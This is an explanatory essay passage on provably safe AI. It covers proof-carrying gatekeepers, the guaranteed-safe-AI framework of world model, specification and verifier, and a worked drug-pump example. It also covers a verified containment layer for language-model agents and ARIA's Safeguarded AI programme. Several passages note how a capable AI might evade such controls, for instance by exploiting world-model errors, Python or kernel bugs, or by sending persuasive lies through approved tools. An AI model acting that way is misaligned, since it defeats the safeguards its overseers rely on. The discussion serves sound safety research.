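Tegmark and Omohundro make the boldest case for trying anyway in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false statement or do something provably impossible. Checking a proof also takes little computation, and they mention a checker for ordinary mathematics that is only 300 lines of Python. Even if people neither understand nor trust an AI, they could therefore require it to supply a proof with each action it proposes, and a simple, trusted machine would block any action without one.

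Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme applies Necula's proof-carrying code to far more than network filters. Processors would run only programs that carry a proof of meeting certain rules. Drones, robots and factories would contain secure hardware that checks the rules before the device acts. In one example, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make the DNA and spreads the virus with drones. Tegmark and Omohundro think their scheme could stop the attack at every stage, because the design software, the processors, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each need a proof of safety.

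Neural networks are hard to prove things about because they have billions of parameters and no readable structure. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy with such proofs will mostly not be neural networks. A network would learn a skill, and AI would then write a conventional program with the same skill, or extract one by working out how the network computes its answers. People would write the program's specification with AI's help, and AI would prove that the program meets it.

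AI could plausibly replace some networks, such as one that has learned to sort lists, with a few lines of code and a proof. But a network that translates novels has learned a huge number of idioms and exceptions, so a program with the same skill might be as hard to read as the network, and nobody has a formal specification of a good translation. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs, predicts that explicit software will not beat machine learning at what machine learning does best. Three years after Tegmark and Omohundro's paper, the most capable AI systems are still neural networks, so a useful guarantee has to work without rewriting them.

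The claim that an AI can't do what is provably impossible also depends on the proof's assumptions. A more capable adversary can't make a valid proof invalid, but it may be better at finding situations where the assumptions fail.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, makes these assumptions an explicit part of the plan. A "guaranteed safe" system needs a world model, which formally describes the environment; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which shows that the AI meets the specification in that model. Without a world model, one can prove only what an AI will output, not what effects that output will have.

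The guarantee does not have to be absolute. It can be an upper limit on the probability of harm, and the paper grades each of the three parts by how much safety it would give if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No measured guarantee |
| 1 | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges' impressions | Improvised tests |
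| 2 | An AI that generates models of cause and effect, tested against models people have made | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests with randomly varied conditions |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks to recognise some concepts | Automated search for failures |
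| 5 | None, because the property holds in every possible world | AI-written rules made of parts that people have audited | The same search, using the AI's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A method that would cover every case if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
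| 9 | | | A sound limit on the probability of failure, or a formal proof |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above. They rank a readable proof highest, but they add in a footnote that level 9 is enough for formal proofs, because people then need to understand only the short program that checks them. There is no such shortcut for the world model, since experts have to audit all of it at level 3, and level 4 requires a proof connecting it to physics. So people can stop reading the AI's plan, but someone has to understand the world model that the proof is about.

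An engineer can model some parts of a system more strictly than others. For example, they might model a sensor very strictly and the people around it much more loosely.

### A pump that must not give too much

Suppose an AI controls a pump that gives a patient a drug, and more than 100 milligrams in the body at once is dangerous. Let $x_t$ be the amount in the body after $t$ hours, $u_t$ the dose the pump then gives, and $r_t$ the fraction of the existing drug that remains an hour later. Doctors say that the body always clears at least a fifth of the drug in an hour. The world model is

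$$x_{t+1} = r_t\,x_t + u_t, \qquad 0 \le r_t \le 0.8$$

and the specification is that $x_t \le 100$ at every hour. The AI may ask for any dose it likes, but a small program between the AI and the pump, often called a gatekeeper, cuts every request above 20 mg down to 20. The theorem is then

$$x_0 \le 100 \;\wedge\; \forall t\,(0 \le r_t \le 0.8 \,\wedge\, 0 \le u_t \le 20) \;\Longrightarrow\; \forall t\;\; x_t \le 100$$

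The proof is by induction. If the body contains at most 100 mg now, it contains at most 0.8 × 100 + 20 = 100 mg an hour later. Nobody has to know how the AI chooses doses or whether it means well.

Now suppose the patient's kidneys are failing, so that 90% of the drug remains after an hour. If the body starts with 100 mg and the AI keeps asking for the largest dose, the amount reaches 110 mg after one hour and passes 150 mg in the seventh, approaching 200 mg. The proof is still valid, and a proof checker would accept it again, but it doesn't apply to this patient because it assumes that $r_t$ never exceeds 0.8. The narrower guarantee that the gatekeeper never orders more than 20 mg in an hour still holds, since it depends only on the program.

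The engineers could change the model to include patients like this one. The largest safe dose is then 10 mg, because 0.9 × 100 + 10 = 100. But this limit applies to everyone, and the last column shows what it does to an ordinary patient, who keeps 80% of the drug each hour:

| Most that any patient is assumed to retain | Largest safe dose per hour | Amount an ordinary patient can build up to |
|---|---|---|
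| 80% | 20 mg | 100 mg |
| 90% | 10 mg | 50 mg |
| 100% | 0 mg | 0 mg |

If the drug works only above 60 mg, the limit in the middle row is safe but too low for the drug to work. A pump that never gives any of the drug meets the specification for any patient who starts below 100 mg, much as the lazy sorting program met its specification.

Measurement helps more than caution does. Suppose a blood test just before each dose gives a reading $y_t$ that is never more than $e$ too low. The gatekeeper can then limit the dose to $100 - y_t - e$, or to nothing if that is negative. Provided that the body can't produce the drug itself,

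$$x_{t+1} \;\le\; x_t + u_t \;\le\; (y_t + e) + (100 - y_t - e) \;=\; 100$$

and if the dose is zero, the amount can't rise. This theorem covers failing kidneys without denying ordinary patients an effective dose, but it relies on the blood test. It also assumes that no nurse gives an extra injection and that 100 mg really is a safe amount for this patient.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend something similar for driverless cars. While the car is running, a monitor checks whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system takes over if they don't. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, likewise argues for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems, and supports this with a proof based on Gödel's reasoning. A monitor works best when the system has a safe action to fall back on, such as stopping, which is usually possible for a pump but not for an aircraft in mid-flight.

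### Can anyone build the model?

Critics doubt that anyone can model the dangers people worry about most. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating a body. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, made of about two billion atoms. A human body has around 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also require data on the body's starting state, and when scientists at Google mapped a millionth of a human brain, the data came to 1.4 petabytes.

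Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this, noting that even a perfect theory of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure. They answer that a model can allow for uncertainty by permitting a range of behaviour, and the verifier then has to show that the AI is safe for all of it. The pump theorem works this way. It needs only an upper limit on how much of the drug remains in the body after an hour, not a prediction of the actual amount.

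This answer works when people know a limit that is both true and narrow enough to be useful. Human behaviour often has no such limit. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by listing a range of things they might do. But a range that covers everything a reader might do after getting advice from a chatbot includes terrible things, so almost no advice could be proved safe.

The guarantee can also take account of the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan proved safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least

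$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If the pump's model has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong each hour, the guarantee is about 85% for a week and practically zero for a year. To guarantee 99.9% for a year, the chance of error would have to be below about one in nine million per hour, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that for a patient. Guarantees for short periods are much easier, and a system can stop and request a new one when the old one expires.

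One can try to measure $\varepsilon$. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) reports that AI systems can learn world models from data with a measurable error. But the error is measured on situations in the data, and a capable AI may choose actions that lead to situations the data doesn't cover. An AI searching for a plan that passes the check will tend to find plans that exploit the world model's mistakes. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of 163 works, also warns that accurate predictions do not make a system safe, since errors can enter through its observations, its memory or the way it carries out a plan.

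Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out the complicated plans in the scenarios people fear most, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because an attacker only needs a model good enough for one plan to work, perhaps after several attempts, while the defender's model has to be right about every plan the AI might propose.

Hatfield-Dodds argues that the framework moves the problem without solving it, because somebody now has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

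The pump example supports both sides. Writing the model down showed that the result depended on the figure of 0.8, which a doctor can challenge without knowing anything about AI. But the proof was one line of arithmetic, and the hard part was the medical knowledge about kidneys. A proof would contribute much more in a power grid with thousands of interacting controllers, because engineers could judge each assumption separately but could not work out by hand what the assumptions imply together.

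### Narrow aims and broad ones

How much a proof can promise depends mainly on how much of the world its model has to describe:

| Aim | What the model must describe |
|---|---|
| The gatekeeper never orders more than 20 mg in an hour | The program and its processor |
| Nobody can log in without valid credentials | The computer's software and hardware |
| A DNA machine makes only sequences on an approved list | The machine and whoever can alter the list |
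| The patient never has more than 100 mg in the body | The pump, the blood test and some physiology |
| A new DNA sequence can't harm anyone | Human biology, other species and what people do with the DNA |
| A chatbot's answers never mislead anyone | Its readers, and whoever they pass the answers on to |

Engineers already achieve some of the narrow aims. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to show that software bugs would not make the Perseverance Mars lander fail. This did not guarantee a successful landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only around a fifth of the risk to software.

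Even a narrow specification can guarantee less than it seems to. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. A system that meets this specification could still let in a thief who has tricked an employee out of a password, because the thief's credentials are valid.

Proposals for provably safe DNA synthesis can be broad or narrow. Tegmark and Omohundro write that AI for biochemical design would make only what is "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds objects that this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't know what all the DNA in the human body does. Defenders answer that the aim was always for a board of experts to approve a list of safe sequences, and for the proof to show only that the machine can't make anything else. Dalrymple and colleagues do give the narrower version,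 a machine that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens".

The narrower version is feasible and worth having, but proving it does not prove the original sentence. The proof now assumes that the experts correctly judged which sequences are safe. Somebody could also order several harmless pieces and join them into a dangerous one, unless the experts considered that when they approved the list.

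Defenders have also suggested a way to prove that a virus can't infect people. One would compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and show that no pair lets the virus in. This requires modelling only a tiny patch of cell surface instead of a body. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work, but an error in that direction is safe. Such a proof is still well beyond current methods, and the specification leaves a lot out. Cholera bacteria make people ill without entering their cells, and a virus that infects only wheat could cause a famine.

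### Guardrails that don't trust the AI

Less than a year after *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* appeared, critics complained that nobody had demonstrated the idea. Moon and Varshney (2026) have since provided a small demonstration of the narrow kind in *Containment Verification*. They verified PocketFlow, the software that receives a language model's requests to read a file or use a tool and carries them out.

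Their proof treats the AI as a procedure with no content, which may return any action whatever. Write $a_i$ for the action that the AI requests at step $i$, $s_i$ for the state of the software, and $e_i$ for what the software then does. The theorem is that, for every possible sequence of requests,

$$\forall i.\;\; \Pi(s_i,\, a_i,\, e_i,\, s_{i+1})$$

where $\Pi$ is the safety policy. Here the policy allows the AI to read files only in its own workspace, to use only tools on an approved list and to take only a limited number of steps. Since the proof covers every request, it doesn't matter how clever the AI is or what it wants. This is the same kind of guarantee as the pump's 20 mg limit.

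Moon and Varshney had AI write the specifications and proofs for two agents, one that reads files and one that looks up documents before answering. In four runs, every part passed verification. The verifier took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through the program, and each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. Both figures are low enough to repeat the process whenever the software changes, though the PocketFlow framework is deliberately minimal and the interface has only four kinds of action.

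The runs also produced a specification error. Moon and Varshney normally hid the code from the AI while it wrote the policy, so that the policy wouldn't merely describe the existing code. When they let it see the second agent's code, it found that one field in the standard policy didn't fit and left that field empty. The rule about that field was then true because it had nothing to apply to, and it passed all three automatic checks on the quality of the specification.

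The guarantee also assumes that the AI can affect things only through the verified layer. If one of the approved tools can run arbitrary commands, the proof guarantees very little. Moon and Varshney correctly write that a more capable AI can't defeat the verified layer through its official interface, but it is more likely to find a way around that layer, for instance through a bug in Python or the operating system. They also recommend an ordinary sandbox, and mention a flaw in the Linux kernel that went unnoticed for nearly a decade.

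The policy also doesn't cover what the AI writes. The AI could use an approved email tool to send a persuasive lie, and Moon and Varshney explicitly leave honesty and manipulation to other methods.

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) describes a method meant to check more of what an action means. It translates each proposed action into a logical formula and uses a solver to test whether the formula contradicts safety rules written by experts. The method assumes, but doesn't prove, that the translation from ordinary language is correct. An unsafe action can also pass the test. "Give the patient some of the drug" doesn't contradict a limit of 20 mg, because some doses are below the limit, but the dose given could still exceed it. Passing the test therefore guarantees safety only if the formula specifies every detail that matters.

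Some theorists argue that no guardrail can work. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can block every dangerous program without also blocking safe ones, if "dangerous" depends on what the program computes. A finite list of forbidden programs isn't enough either, because infinitely many programs do the same dangerous thing.

The paper's title claims more than its theorem shows, because the theorem does not rule out a guardrail that sometimes rejects safe programs. A guardrail that rejects every program without a valid safety proof never lets a dangerous one through, provided the specification is right. It will also reject some safe programs that nobody has managed to prove safe, but their developers can rewrite them in a form that is easier to verify.

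In practice, a guardrail works only where someone has installed it. Some advocates hope to avoid dangerous agents by building AI tools that only answer questions. Hatfield-Dodds points out that anyone can turn such a tool into an agent by asking it for the best next action, having it write the answer as commands for a robot, and repeating this in a loop. A gatekeeper on the robot could stop harmful commands, but the robot's owner may not want one.

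### ARIA's change of direction

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started in 2024, with Dalrymple as its first director. It originally aimed to show that AI could do economically valuable work in areas such as power grids under mathematical guarantees. Success was supposed to help persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

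ARIA has since changed most of this plan. In November 2025 it abandoned a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann, who also co-wrote the framework, now directs the programme, and Dalrymple advises it. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that ARIA moved £18 million from developing specialised AI to software tools for modelling and verification.

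ARIA also dropped a planned round of funding for AI that controls physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. On the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA says it changed course because the original plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and events have disproved this. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient to AI. Hatfield-Dodds's doubts about restricting people to safe tools look well founded here, though the cause was commercial and political rather than mathematical.

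There is better evidence for the new focus. In an earlier American programme, HACMS, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration is a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The 2026 call for proposals also offered money to teams to attack verified systems, which is sensible because many faults in verified software have come from outside the proofs.

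The programme has produced less so far for physical systems. ARIA's main example is a team working on medicine supplies, which has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of the supply chains and begun working with companies to test its ideas. This is useful groundwork, but the team has not yet produced an AI controller with a proved guarantee. ARIA's later list, *Funded projects*, shows that some theoretical projects have closed while others continue, including one on certifying AI agents in the world. Funding for cybersecurity remains open.

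Ammann still hopes to extend the methods to physical systems, including energy, transport and medical devices, before ARIA's programme ends in late 2027. The change of direction doesn't show that guarantees for these systems are impossible, but it postpones the hardest test of the programme's original idea.

Ammann also expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme therefore includes developing ways to help people examine these, for example by using AI to look for hidden assumptions and awkward cases. For the pump, such a tool should flag the case where the patient's kidneys fail.
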